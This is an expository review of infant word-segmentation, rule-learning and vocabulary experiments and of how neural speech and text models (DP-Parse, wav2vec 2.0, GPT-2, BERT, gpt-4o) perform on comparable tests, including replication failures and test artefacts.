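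Their second simulation used the recordings from a 2015 experiment in which infants heard two-syllable invented words in eight women's voices. The network again predicted syllables inside words better than other syllables. The infants had listened longer to the words in the first part of the test and to the part-words in the second. Prediction accuracy alone doesn't explain this change, so a model of the infants would also need to explain how their interest shifts as they become familiar with the sounds.

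### Giving the Italian recordings to a model

Swingley and Algayres used the Italian sentences that the infants had heard. They argue that models of word learning should start from sound because infants begin to learn words before they have clearly learned the consonants and vowels of their language. Even a listener who knows the phonemes can't always hear them. In one test, English-speaking adults listened to consonants and their neighbouring vowels cut from speech to infants. The adults were right more than half the time on only about half of the consonants that began words and a third of those that ended them.

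Their model, DP-Parse, starts with wav2vec 2.0 already trained on about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks, which they consider close to the amount of speech a North American infant has heard by eight months. A small extra network then turns any piece of speech, however long, into a single list of numbers. This network trains on the Italian passage, which is less than a minute long, using pieces of the passage and copies altered in pitch or length. It learns to give a piece and its altered copy similar lists, and different pieces different lists. Two recordings of "bici" should therefore get similar lists.

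DP-Parse then looks for words in five steps:

1. It places a possible boundary every 40 milliseconds, about half the length of a phoneme, and computes a list of numbers for every piece of speech between two boundaries, up to a length of 800 milliseconds.
2. It estimates how frequent each piece is. No two pieces of sound are identical, so it can't simply count repetitions. Instead, it compares the piece with a collection of pieces that it has already cut out, and counts the similar ones, giving more weight to the most similar. In the first round, the collection comes from cutting up the passage at random.
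3. It turns the estimates into probabilities that each piece is a word, with frequent pieces more probable.
4. For each sentence, it searches for the division into pieces whose probabilities have the highest product.
5. It updates the collection with the pieces from these divisions and starts another round. It stops when the total probability of the passage no longer rises.

The researchers ran the model 100 times on each of four passages, two from each of the Italian studies. They counted a success when the model cut out one of the four target words exactly, with no extra sounds. In all four passages, it found the high-probability words more often than the low-probability words. This agrees with the findings of both studies, in which infants preferred the high-probability words.

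The 100 runs make it unlikely that a lucky random start produced the result for any one passage. But there are only four passages, and if the model had no tendency to find high-probability words more often, all four would still favour them by chance about one time in sixteen. The result is more convincing because the effect also appears when the same word is compared across passages. "Bici", for example, is a high-probability word in one passage and a low-probability word in the matching passage. Across the words in both studies, the model found the high-probability version more often in every case except one.

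### Why frequent syllables break up a word

DP-Parse gets this result without computing transitional probabilities. Swingley and Algayres explain it by competition between a word and its parts. If "bi" occurs 18 times in a passage, the model tends to cut it out as a separate piece, even when "ci" comes next. Some of the six occurrences of "bici" then no longer count towards its frequency, which makes the model less likely to keep the word whole in the next round. "Fu" occurs only in "fuga", so "fuga" has no such competition.

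This is close to how PARSER works, but with recorded speech as the input. The infants' preference therefore doesn't prove that they calculate transitional probabilities, because an infant who only remembered frequent stretches of sound could prefer the same words.

The researchers also found that the model often cut out the competing syllables when they were stressed first syllables such as "bi", but less often when they were unstressed second syllables. The one exception to the main result was "melo" in the backward study. The model found it more often when "lo" also occurred in other words, although the extra occurrences should have made it harder to find. This fits the competition explanation reasonably well, because the model rarely cut out "lo" by itself in that passage, so little competed with "melo". But competition doesn't explain why the model often cut out "bi" and "ca" in the same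 passage, where they occurred only inside "bici" and "casa".

We don't know whether infants had the same trouble with "melo", because the Italian studies don't report results for each word. If infants who heard that passage also failed to prefer the high-probability words over "melo", this would be much stronger evidence for the model than the overall preference.

### Finding about one word in eighteen

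The model missed most of the words. On average it cut out a target word exactly on 11 per cent of its occurrences, and in most sentences it never found the target in any of the 100 runs. In one passage from the first study the figure was only 5.3 per cent. The infants heard that passage three times, and therefore heard each word 18 times, so the model's equivalent is

18 × 0.053 ≈ 0.95

or about one correct example of each word. Infants who heard this passage did prefer the high-probability words. Swingley and Algayres doubt that one example would be enough to produce a preference.

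The model often extracted a target word with one or two extra sounds attached. Counting these near misses as successes mostly kept or increased the advantage of the high-probability words. A few near misses on top of a correct example might make a word more familiar to infants, although in other experiments, infants who had learned a word did not respond to a slightly different form as if it were the same word.

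Infants may also adapt to a new voice and language faster than the model does. To imitate this, the researchers trained the model further to give similar representations to stretches of the passage with the same phonemes. It then found more of the target words. The advantage of the high-probability words grew in two passages and shrank in the other two, but never reversed. Infants had no phoneme labels, so this shows only that better representations of the sound would raise the model's low scores.

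DP-Parse also goes through the passage repeatedly, revising all its earlier decisions, whereas an infant hears the sentences in order once, or three times in this experiment. The researchers concede that infants are unlikely to do anything like this repeated revision. PARSER has the same kind of competition between words and syllables but works through its input in order, so the competition doesn't depend on the revision.

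### Models that read phonemes

Finding words is much easier for a text model that receives phonemes. In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on phoneme transcripts of speech from children's surroundings, in 31 languages. They removed the spaces between words but kept the boundaries between utterances, so "What do you see" became one unbroken string of phonemes. The models learned to predict each phoneme from the ones before it.

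They then used the model's predictions to look for word boundaries. Like Elman, they tried placing a boundary wherever the next phoneme was hard to predict. They measured this difficulty in three ways, including how little probability the model had given the phoneme that came next. They also tried a cue that Morten Christiansen and colleagues had used in 1998, the probability that the utterance is about to end. The end of an utterance is always the end of a word, so a model that has learned which sounds come before a pause can use them to help find word endings inside an utterance.

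In every language, the trained models placed boundaries significantly better than untrained models. About 180,000 words of training were enough, and more speech and larger models added little. The probability of an utterance ending was the best cue overall. Infants in the 1996 experiment couldn't use this cue because their stream had no pauses, but infants at home hear pauses often.

The scores are hard to compare between languages. An untrained model, which in effect places boundaries at random, scored an F1 of 55 in Cantonese and 20 in Quechua. Words in the transcripts average 2.4 phonemes in Cantonese and 6.2 in Quechua, so a random guess is right about 42 per cent of the time in Cantonese and 16 per cent in Quechua. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect word endings from the models' internal representations. With untrained models, these classifiers were right 68 per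 cent of the time in Italian and 51 per cent in French, against the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Four vowels end 84 per cent of the Italian words, so a classifier can do quite well by recognising only those vowels.

Goriely and Buttery use their models to show that transcripts in many languages contain enough information to find many word boundaries. They don't claim to have simulated how children learn. DP-Parse has a far harder task because it must also work out which stretches of sound are alike, from less than a minute of Italian. Because the inputs differ so much, its low scores are weak evidence about whether it or a phoneme model is closer to an infant.

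### How reliable the infant result is

Black and Bergmann (2017), in *Quantifying infants' statistical word segmentation*, pooled the infant studies. They found a small but significant effect in experiments closely modeled on the 1996 study, but the average effect was not significant across all studies in which infants could use transitional probabilities to find words. In both groups, the effect differed between natural and synthetic speech.

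A model that shows a large and reliable effect would not match the pooled infant results well, so we should be more careful with models. But the average may understate what infants learn, because opposite preferences may partly cancel out. Infants listened longer to part-words in 1996 but longer to high-probability words in the Italian studies.

Brain recordings avoid this problem because they don't depend on what infants prefer. *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* (2009) reports that the brains of sleeping newborns responded to word boundaries marked only by syllable statistics. In the first experiment of *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates*, 34 babies one to four days old heard streams of two-syllable words such as "petu". The syllables came in six voices that changed at random, at a rate of four syllables, or two words,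 per second. Electrodes on the scalp picked up rhythms at both the syllable rate and the word rate. When the order of the syllables was random, only the syllable rhythm appeared.

In the second experiment, the syllables were random, but the voices came in fixed pairs, so that one voice always followed a certain other voice. The brain activity of these 33 newborns also tracked the pairs, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how well it did so. Newborns evidently pick up this kind of regularity in voices as well as in syllables. Since pairs of voices don't help with finding words, the ability seems to be a general one that also helps with language.

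Only the syllable pairs produced a later brain response that the researchers interpret as a possible forerunner of the response adults show to words. That interpretation would suggest that newborns already treat the pairs as candidate words. But the two groups did not differ significantly when compared directly, so the evidence that the response is specific to syllables is weak. The same team had previously found that both newborns and adults could track the probabilities in a stream of four-syllable words without dividing it into words.

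### Whether infants end up with words

A listener can notice that "golatu" is a likely sequence without storing it as a word. Endress and de Seyssel (2025) argue in *The specificity of sequential statistical learning* that statistical learning helps people predict what comes next but doesn't give them memories of words.

They played adults the streams from the second 1996 experiment, with 90 repetitions of each word instead of 45, and asked them to say or type any words they remembered. After the continuous stream, 82 per cent produced no words. About 70 per cent recalled neither a word nor a part-word, and the others were as likely to produce a part-word as a word. But when these participants had to choose between the two, they preferred the words, so they had learned the statistics. The researchers had excluded anyone who scored below chance on this choice. Other participants, who heard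 the same words with a short silence after each, did remember words.

This is a problem for PARSER, which builds up a list of words as it learns. Endress and de Seyssel found that it couldn't explain the recall results. They also addressed what they considered the strongest evidence for stored chunks, which is that people in several experiments recognised a whole two-syllable word better than two syllables from a longer word. Chunking models explain this easily, because only the whole word is in memory. But Endress and de Seyssel reproduced the pattern with a network that stores no chunks and instead strengthens the links between syllables that are active together. This worked for most of the network's settings, though the result for the last two syllables of a longer word depended on them.

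The recall experiment tested adults, and recalling a word aloud is much harder than recognising it. An infant could remember "golatu" well enough to recognise it, or to attach a meaning to it later, and still fail a test like this. Some evidence also suggests that infants treat the sequences as possible words. In an experiment that Saffran published in 2001, infants who had heard a stream of invented words could then distinguish those words from part-words at the end of short English sentences, but not at the end of similar nonsense sentences. If the infants had treated the words only as likely sequences of sound, the English sentences should have made no difference.

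Endress and de Seyssel also question how continuous speech is. People speak in short phrases with their own melody and timing, and even newborns are sensitive to the edges of these phrases. An infant who hears "thebaby" as one group only has to decide between "the" plus "baby" and "theba" plus "by", rather than find a word in two minutes of unbroken syllables. In their second experiment, adults used transitional probabilities to divide three-syllable groups mainly when the stream was continuous. They did so much less when there were silences between the groups, although the silences helped them remember words.

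## Learning abstract patterns and artificial grammars

An infant who has learned that "la" follows "go" in a stream of invented words has learned only about those two syllables. Grammar has to work for new words too. For example, anyone who hears of a "blicket" can talk about three blickets. Researchers have therefore tested whether infants can learn a pattern from one set of syllables and recognise it in another, and have since run similar tests on text and speech models.

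### An old pattern in new syllables

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of synthesised three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti" and "li na na". In a head-turn test, all of them then heard sentences made of new syllables, half ABA ("wo fe wo") and half ABB ("wo fe fe"). They listened for an average of 9.0 seconds to the pattern that was new to them and 6.3 seconds to the familiar one. Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the new pattern.

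Transitional probabilities can't explain the result, because "wo" and "fe" never occurred in the first phase. But the infants could have learned a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants. In both "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo", the vocal cords vibrate for the first and last consonants but not for the middle one. In a second experiment, every consonant in the first phase was voiced, so there was no such sequence to learn, and infants still listened longer to the new pattern (7.35 seconds compared with 5.6). The third experiment compared AAB with ABB, so infants couldn't succeed just by noticing that only one pattern contained an immediate repetition. All 16 infants listened longer to the new pattern.

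Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules over variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", in which any syllable can fill each position. They also trained an Elman recurrent network on the sentences, and it could not tell the two patterns apart in new syllables. Such a network adjusts the connections of each input unit separately, so it learns nothing about "wo" if that syllable has its own unit that was never active in training.

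### Rules or a sense of sameness

Connectionists, who explain thinking with networks that have no explicit rules, replied that infants bring prior knowledge to the experiment. Later in 1999, Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman described a recurrent network that was first trained on a long series of syllables to signal whether each one matched the one before. After further training on the infants' sentences, it responded differently to ABA and ABB patterns made of new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal already contained the rule, since something outside the network had to decide which syllables were the same.

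An infant could succeed in all three experiments by comparing only the last two syllables, which match in ABB but not in ABA or AAB. Marcus and colleagues saw this possibility for the third experiment, but answered that recognising a repetition in new syllables already requires storing one item and comparing the next with it, which most networks of the time could not do. Ansgar Endress has since modelled a simple brain circuit that responds to repeated items and needs no training. So the dispute is partly about whether "same as the last one" counts as an algebraic rule. If it does, infants could have one such rule without a general ability to learn others.

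### Trouble with the infant result

Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 63 experiments of this type with 1,318 infants. They concluded that infants learn such patterns best from meaningful material, such as speech or pictures of animals. The pooled results showed an overall preference for the new pattern but also signs of publication bias, as Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*. No one had published an exact replication, so Geambașu and colleagues carried out a close one.

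Researchers repeated the second experiment with the original syllables, testing 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. Infants listened for 6.60 seconds to the new pattern and 6.52 seconds to the familiar one, a difference of 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.75 in the original. The results were about three times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one, which statisticians call moderate evidence for no effect. One laboratory didn't randomise the order of the test trials, and another lost the last three trials for ten infants. The syllables also came from an English synthesiser and may have sounded foreign to Dutch infants.

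Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. They found strong evidence of no effect, and no sign of rule learning in 30 of the 31 samples. A foreign accent can hardly explain this result, because the study used a new set of syllables made for international use. Age, testing method and the number of languages an infant heard made no significant difference. *Brief Report* describes 86 of these infants who were tested twice, six months apart, and showed no evidence of rule learning at either age.

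Infants may learn abstract patterns without showing it in how long they listen. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) warn that infant methods have limitations that larger samples can't fix. In 2008, Judit Gervain and colleagues found that newborns' brains respond more strongly to ABB sequences than to ABC sequences, which have no repetition. This is good evidence that newborns notice an immediate repetition, but not that they can learn ABA in two minutes and apply it to new syllables.

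### The triples in a text model

In *Is the Computation of Abstract Sameness Relations Human-Like in Neural Language Models?*, Thoma and Roth (2022) applied the 1999 design to three text models, BERT, XLNet and GPT-2. They replaced syllables with tokens, the words and word fragments that text models process. For each trial, they drew two A tokens and two B tokens at random, for example "river" and "shrill" for A and "hue" and "rt" for B. These make four triples per pattern, such as "river hue hue". The model received each triple four times in random order, with full stops in place of the pauses between sentences, and then a triple of new tokens.

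The response was the model's surprise at the new triple, which took the place of listening time:

surprise = −log₂ P(second token) − log₂ P(third token)

The first token doesn't count, because no pattern could help to predict it. Thoma and Roth averaged 12,288 measurements for each combination of patterns.

In all three models, new ABB triples caused the least surprise whichever pattern came before. This general preference for ABB wouldn't matter if the examples still shifted it, because half the infants heard each pattern and a fixed preference would cancel out across the two groups. The table gives the average surprise, in bits, for the two patterns from the first two infant experiments.

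| Model | After ABA examples: new ABA, new ABB | After ABB examples: new ABA, new ABB |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.16, 68.41 | 71.09, 69.41 |
| XLNet | 41.95, 40.26 | 41.88, 40.26 |
| GPT-2 | 57.69, 57.60 | 57.63, 57.54 |

If the models had learned the pattern, ABA would be less surprising relative to ABB after ABA examples than after ABB examples. But the gap between ABA and ABB barely changes. Thoma and Roth also tried triples that were common in the models' training text, but this did not help.

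Some of the scores are strangely high. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would score 2 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 31 bits, compared with GPT-2's 57. A model can score above 31 bits if it gives most of the probability to other tokens, such as those in the examples. But GPT-2's score was also almost the same when a token repeated the one before it, as in ABB, as when the token was new, as in ABC (57.54 and 57.72 bits after ABB examples). Models of this kind usually learn to give recent words a higher probability, so something may have gone wrong in the scoring.

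This is an early result about models from 2018 and 2019. Thoma and Roth also tried a single prompt on GPT-3, a much larger model. The prompt contained three examples, each giving two syllables and then the same syllables as an ABA triple, such as "an ba: an ba an". Given "da ru", GPT-3 correctly continued with "da ru da" and then made up more triples of the same form. Smaller versions failed. One informal trial with one pattern proves little, but large language models are now well known for generalising from a few examples in a prompt, as Ma and Xu note in *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025).

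Thoma and Roth concluded that infants compute sameness better than the models they tested, and said that infants can do the task within days of birth. That comparison looks much weaker after *ManyBabies 3*, the largest study, because the average infant in it resembled a model whose responses don't depend on the examples.

### Tone patterns and the sounds a network has heard

In *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*, Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025) tested the speech model wav2vec 2.0 on patterns in sound. They trained it to fill gaps in 900 hours of recordings, split equally among speech, music and environmental sounds such as barking and engines. They then froze its weights so that it could not learn anything permanent from the test.

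Each test was a single recording of a random sequence, then a regular one, then another random one. To measure surprise at a tone or syllable, the researchers masked it and calculated the model's contrastive loss, its error in picking out the true sound. They repeated this for every sound in the recording, each time blanking out everything after it so that the model could use only earlier sounds.

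They used four kinds of regular sequence, each from an earlier experiment on people:

- The syllable stream of four invented words from 1996. Surprise fell for the second and third syllables of each word.
- A cycle of 5 or 20 tones that repeats. Surprise jumped at the first tone that broke the cycle.
- Groups of five tones, such as XXXXY, repeated until one group ends differently. After many repetitions of XXXXY, the odd one out is XXXXX, although it is the more uniform group. The model detected this too.
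- Ten sequences of 16 tones, each made from two tones and differing in how long a description they need. Surprise fell more slowly for the complex sequences, which people also find harder.

A model could do all this by memorizing which sound came next the last time. The closest test to the 1999 experiment therefore used two new tones each time the 16-tone sequence repeated, so that only the pattern stayed the same. Surprise still fell for most of the sequences, though not for the two most complex. The network has no built-in rules or variables, so this is good evidence that a general learning method can produce sensitivity to abstract patterns. How the network does this remains unclear, as Orhan and colleagues say.

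The ability grew during training, and simple patterns came first. The model could detect a break such as XXXXY after XXXXX once it had processed about three weeks of sound, but it needed about three months to detect XXXXX after XXXXY. Three-month-old infants can also detect the latter, though the researchers warn against directly equating the model's training time with an infant's age. Three months of sound is about 2,200 hours if it is uninterrupted, so in that case the model must have gone through its 900 hours of recordings more than once.

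Orhan and colleagues then trained separate models on each type of sound. The models trained on music acquired the ability fastest, and those trained on environmental sounds acquired it more slowly. The models trained only on speech never acquired it, failing all four kinds of test even when the test sounds were syllables. The researchers suggest that detecting repetition would not have helped these models during training. On a measure that is low for repetitive sequences, they found averages of 0.21 for written music and 0.75 for phoneme transcripts of speech.

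This doesn't mean that infants need music to find words, because the speech was 951 hours of audiobooks, which are far less repetitive than the way people talk to babies. Speech alone can also be enough if the weights keep changing, as they did in Rohrlich and O'Reilly's network during the syllable stream.

Unlike an infant, the model has a perfect record of up to 20 seconds of sound but no long-term memory of earlier sequences. Its results became unreliable when the gaps between sounds were longer than 200 milliseconds. The sentences played to infants in the 1999 experiment had gaps of 250 milliseconds between syllables, so the model might well have failed on the original recordings for reasons unrelated to the patterns.

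### Plural endings in a prompt

Researchers use other artificial languages to test how learners treat exceptions. In 2016, Kathryn Schuler and colleagues taught children and adults nine invented nouns, such as "mawg", using pictures and short sentences. Some nouns took the regular plural ending "-ka", and each of the others had its own, such as "-po" or "-lee". The learners then had to give the plurals of six new nouns.

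The experiment tested the linguist Charles Yang's proposal that children adopt a rule for N words only if it has at most N ÷ ln N exceptions. For nine nouns, the limit is 9 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 4.1, so children should adopt the rule if there are four exceptions but not if there are six.

Ma and Xu turned the lessons into 13 short paragraphs and put them in a prompt for two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini, which is trained to reason before answering. The models then filled in blanks with the plurals of the same six test nouns. The table shows how often each group used "-ka", as a percentage.

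| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 91.7 | 16.9 |
| Adults | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| o3-mini | 75.6 | 56.7 |
| gpt-4o | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Plurals with "-ka" in the lessons | 75.5 | 59.2 |

The children behaved as Yang's rule predicts, while the adults used "-ka" roughly in proportion to how often they had encountered it. Ma and Xu conclude that o3-mini resembles the adults. The averages look alike, but the evidence is weak because each condition had only ten adults and 15 model runs. The 19-point drop wasn't significant, but with so few runs it could still be real. Like the children, gpt-4o used "-ka" much less when most nouns were exceptions, but it didn't adopt the rule as they did when most nouns were regular.

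The 15 runs also used only three orderings of the paragraphs, with five runs for each. gpt-4o was set to always choose its most probable next word, so its five runs on each ordering should give nearly the same answers. Its results are therefore closer to a sample of three than to a sample of 15 people.

In a second experiment, gpt-4o and o3-mini were given 24 sentences of an artificial grammar in the prompt and judged whether new sentences were grammatical. People made fewer errors as the test went on, especially when the small marker words of the language were frequent. Neither model improved, and the frequency of the markers had no effect on either. o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, and in many runs its explanation was that it had looked for an exact match among the 24 examples. gpt-4o made slightly fewer errors than people but rejected about 40 per cent of the grammatical sentences.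 When Ma and Xu asked it to explain the grammar, its answers never identified which markers went with which words. Its correct rejections are therefore weak evidence that it had learned the grammar.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

Researchers can also train a model from scratch on an artificial language. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) did this in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, using very small transformers, the type of network behind current text models. They wanted to know whether such a network first learns narrow patterns and then combines them, as some researchers think children do, or first learns broad patterns and restricts them later.

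Every sentence in their language had one word from each of four categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. Q had 40 words, divided into two halves that each contained two groups of 10. The earlier words in a sentence determined which group the Q word came from. After each stage of training, the researchers gave 100 models the first three words of a sentence and calculated the total probability that each model assigned to the words in the correct group, in the half containing that group and in Q as a whole.

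The models learned the broad category first. The sum for Q rose early, followed by the sum for the correct half and then the sum for the group. The gaps between the sums are the evidence for this, because all three would have risen together if the models had started with the narrow patterns. The order alone is weak evidence, because the group is part of the half and the half is part of Q, so a broader sum can never be smaller than a narrower one. After 15,000 steps, one model ranked all 40 Q words above every other word but mixed up the four groups. It assigned higher probabilities to some combinations that never occurred in training than to some that did. In another model, the internal representations of words separated into the broad categories by 24,000 steps, the halves by 69,000 and the groups of 10 by 134,000.

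Children overgeneralise too, as when they say "goed", but many of their early sentence patterns seem tied to particular verbs. The experiment can't show that children learn differently from transformers in general. These networks represented each word with only four numbers, which may leave little room for detail early on. The language also had no meanings, and no word was much more frequent than the others in its category. Verbs such as "want" are very frequent in real speech, and a child may learn how to use them long before forming a category of verbs.

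### Prompts, training and two minutes of listening

"Learning" refers to different processes in these experiments. Wang and colleagues' networks and the 1999 recurrent network learned through many thousands of lasting changes to their weights. In the tests by Thoma and Roth, Ma and Xu, and Orhan and colleagues, the weights stayed fixed and the examples were part of the input. The network had exact access to the examples for every prediction, but they left no trace in it afterwards.

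An infant listening to two minutes of syllables has to rely on memory, because each sound is gone at once, and the experience may leave lasting changes in the brain. The infant also has seven months of earlier experience. "Wo" was new in the experiment, but an American baby has heard its sounds thousands of times, whereas the recurrent network had never received any input for "wo". The network's failure therefore doesn't conflict with the success of Orhan and colleagues' model, which was trained on months of sound before it was tested on the tones. The fairest comparison might be a network that is trained on what infants hear at home and then changes its weights during two minutes of syllables, without keeping a recording of them.

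Text models trained on large parts of the internet may also have seen the experiment itself in their training data. The syllables of the 1999 study appear in a famous paper and many later ones. Ma and Xu reused Schuler's published nouns, so a model could in principle have drawn on descriptions of the original study. There is little sign of this in the answers, since gpt-4o never identified "-ka" as the regular ending when asked. Thoma and Roth's random tokens largely avoid the problem. For the plurals, researchers could repeat the test with several sets of newly invented nouns and endings. If the published set consistently gave different results from the new ones, the models were probably using more than the prompt.

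## Recognising words and building a vocabulary

An infant who picks "golatu" out of a stream of syllables may have learned only that these syllables often occur together. To know a word, a child has to recognise it in ordinary speech and connect it with a meaning. Researchers have tested models for both abilities and compared how quickly, and in what order, models and children acquire them.

### Test words from speech to children

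In the spot-the-word test, a model should assign a higher probability to a real word than to an invented one. Earlier versions used a vocabulary suited to audiobooks, including "rhapsodize" and "zirconium". For *BabySLM*, Lavechin, Sy and colleagues (2023) instead took words from CHILDES, a large database of transcribed conversations with children. They removed mispronunciations and inventions such as "insectasaurus", which left about 28,000 American English words.

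For each real word, a program then generated several matching invented words, such as "lello", "pello" and "sello" for "hello". To keep models from succeeding merely by preferring common sounds, the researchers chose the invented words so that the number with more common phonemes and phoneme pairs than the real word equalled the number with rarer ones. They dropped real words for which this was impossible. The final test has more than 90,000 pairs for 18,000 words. It is available as phonemes and as recordings in ten synthetic voices, so text models and speech models can take the same test.

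Lavechin and colleagues trained a text model and a speech model on the same 128 hours of American parents talking with their children, then tested both on pairs of real and made-up words. The text model, a small recurrent network trained on phoneme transcripts, preferred the real word about 75 per cent of the time. The speech model, STELA, was trained on the recordings and scored 57 per cent on one set of pairs and 47 per cent on another, which the researchers consider close to chance. STELA also stayed at chance after training on 1,024 hours of recordings from devices that children wore at home, but it improved strongly when trained on the same amount of audiobooks.

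The text model began to beat chance after about 150,000 words, or 16 hours of speech. From then on, it gained about the same number of points each time the input doubled. Its task was easier than STELA's because it received phonemes instead of sound. STELA was also trained on home recordings but tested on clear synthetic speech. Infants cope with the move from a noisy home to a quiet laboratory, so Lavechin and colleagues argue that models should have to as well.

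Later text models scored much higher. *From Babble to Words* describes versions of GPT-2 trained on 100 million words written as phonemes, about 80 times as many as in the 128 hours of recordings. Versions that read one phoneme at a time scored 89.6 per cent with word boundaries marked in their input and 87.8 per cent without. Versions that read the same material in larger chunks scored only 67.3 per cent with boundaries and 71.2 per cent without. The score evidently depends on how the input is divided, as well as on how many words the model was trained on.

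### Pairs that can be solved from sound patterns

These scores may overstate how many words the models know. In *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026) compared the three-phoneme sequences, which the designers had not balanced, in 17,706 of the BabySLM pairs. The real word had the more typical sequences in 70.3 per cent of them. A model that knew no words could therefore score about 70 per cent, not far below the recurrent network's 75 per cent, by learning which three-phoneme sequences are common in English.

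Ku and Pierrehumbert then built a test that pairs each real word with an invented one that has the same number of phonemes and an almost equally typical sequence. In a harder version, they paired unusual-sounding real words with typical-sounding invented ones, such as "gestalt" with "plation" and "kinetic" with "noment". They gave both versions to eight text models trained on 10 or 100 million words. When the pairs were matched and the real word was long enough to span several input units, the models were right 77 to 82 per cent of the time. On the harder pairs they were right only 40 to 51 per cent of the time, and the phoneme models trained on more words did worse than those trained on fewer.

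Ku and Pierrehumbert conclude that the earlier results were partly an artefact of the test. This seems right, because the models' success on matched pairs is evidence that they had learned something about particular words beyond three-phoneme patterns, while the reversed pairs show that typical sound patterns can outweigh this knowledge, at least for words like "gestalt", which few three-year-olds would recognise.

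A preference for real words also doesn't show that a model has learned what they mean. In a separate test with 68 words that children learn early, Ku and Pierrehumbert checked whether the models represented a word such as "cow" as closer to another animal than to an associated word such as "milk". The models succeeded on 49 to 61 per cent of trials, where chance is 50. When the alternative was an unrelated word, they succeeded on 60 to 86 per cent. They had therefore learned something about which words go together, but they often failed to distinguish words for the same kind of thing from words that are often mentioned together.

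### Looking for words inside speech models

A simple classifier can often identify words from the internal representations of a large speech model. This doesn't show that the model treats words as units, because a representation that encodes the three phonemes of "cat" is enough to identify the word. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) tried to determine whether HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, both trained on English, represent words as units or only encode their phonemes.

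Researchers ran audiobook recordings through speech models and took the representation of each 20-millisecond slice. A classifier then had to identify which of 8,217 words a slice came from, using only that slice's representation. With representations from the best layers, it was right somewhat more than 90 per cent of the time.

Huo and Dunbar then removed information about phonemes by subtracting, roughly, the average representation of the phoneme in each slice. Suppose slices of the vowel in "cat" average (4, 1) across all words, and one slice from "cat" is (5, 3). Subtraction leaves (1, 2). If the remainder is usually near (1, 2) in "cat" but near (−1, −2) in "map", the classifier can still tell the words apart, and it can't be using the vowel's identity. The researchers repeated the procedure with sequences of two and three phonemes.

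They checked that the subtraction worked by training another classifier to identify the phonemes. In HuBERT's ninth layer, its accuracy fell from 86 to 28 per cent. Always guessing the most common phoneme would give 11.6 per cent, so some phoneme information was left. One reason is that the researchers had left sequences containing a whole word out of the averages, to avoid removing the words along with the phonemes. When they included these sequences, phoneme accuracy fell below 16 per cent in most layers.

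Removing single phonemes hardly changed the overall pattern of word recognition. Removing three-phoneme sequences made recognition much worse in most layers, but words could still be identified well in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. For words of three to six phonemes, accuracy fell substantially in those layers too, but it stayed well above what the classifier would get by guessing the most common word of the right length. It was also above the 50.3 per cent the classifier would get by guessing the most common word for each three-phoneme sequence.

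Huo and Dunbar's answer is therefore a qualified yes. The later layers represent which word is being spoken, in a way that can't be reduced to the few phonemes around each moment. HuBERT's training didn't guarantee this, because it hides stretches as short as 200 milliseconds, or about three phonemes, which a model could learn to fill in without tracking whole words. But the models may have encoded longer strings of sound rather than words, since the subtraction leaves three phonemes of a six-phoneme word. The experiment also doesn't show that the models represent anything about meaning.

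Identifying words with a classifier trained on labelled recordings is also very different from finding them unaided, as a child must. When Huo and Dunbar used an unsupervised method to find words in HuBERT's representations, the method's F1 score for segmenting whole words was only about 16 per cent, rising to 17 per cent after they removed phoneme information.

### Connecting words with pictures

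A model that only receives sound can't learn that "dog" refers to dogs. Visually grounded speech models learn from pictures paired with spoken descriptions. One network turns the recording into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the picture. Training makes the two lists more alike when the recording and picture belong together and less alike when they don't. The model receives no information about where words begin or which object a word names. It has to learn which stretch of sound goes with which part of the picture from thousands of captions like "a dog runs past a red car".

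Räsänen reviews a decade of these models. In 2021, Khazar Khorrami and Räsänen found that information about phonemes was clearest in the speech network's early layers, information about syllables in the middle layers and information about words in the deeper ones. They could also locate word boundaries from the network's activity well above chance, although it was never trained to divide speech into words. Infants might likewise find words by connecting longer stretches of speech with what they see, without a separate mechanism for segmentation. One model learned to distinguish singular from plural nouns but was poor at verbs, probably because still pictures don't show actions well.

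Much of the speech infants hear is about things they can't see, and it rarely describes a scene the way a caption does. For a 2025 study, Khorrami and Räsänen therefore used published estimates of how often infants hear the name of an object in view. They reduced a large collection of captioned photographs to match these rates for 80 common objects, giving the model the equivalent of two, four or six months of naming. Before that, they trained it on speech alone to represent the first six months of life.

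The model learned to tell word forms apart and to match words with objects, and its vocabulary grew roughly as infants' vocabularies do between six and twelve months. It failed if it started on the pictures without the listening phase. When objects are rarely named, a learner may need to know the sounds of the language reasonably well before it can benefit from the naming. The naming rates were realistic, but the speech consisted of captions describing photographs, so the rest of the input was easier than a child's.

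In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on recordings from a camera that one child wore on the head over a long period. The model received images of what the child saw and transcripts of what people said, and it learned which objects many of the words referred to. The recordings of one child's everyday life therefore contained enough information to learn a good number of word meanings. But because the speech was already transcribed, the model did not have to recognise the same word in different voices and sentences.

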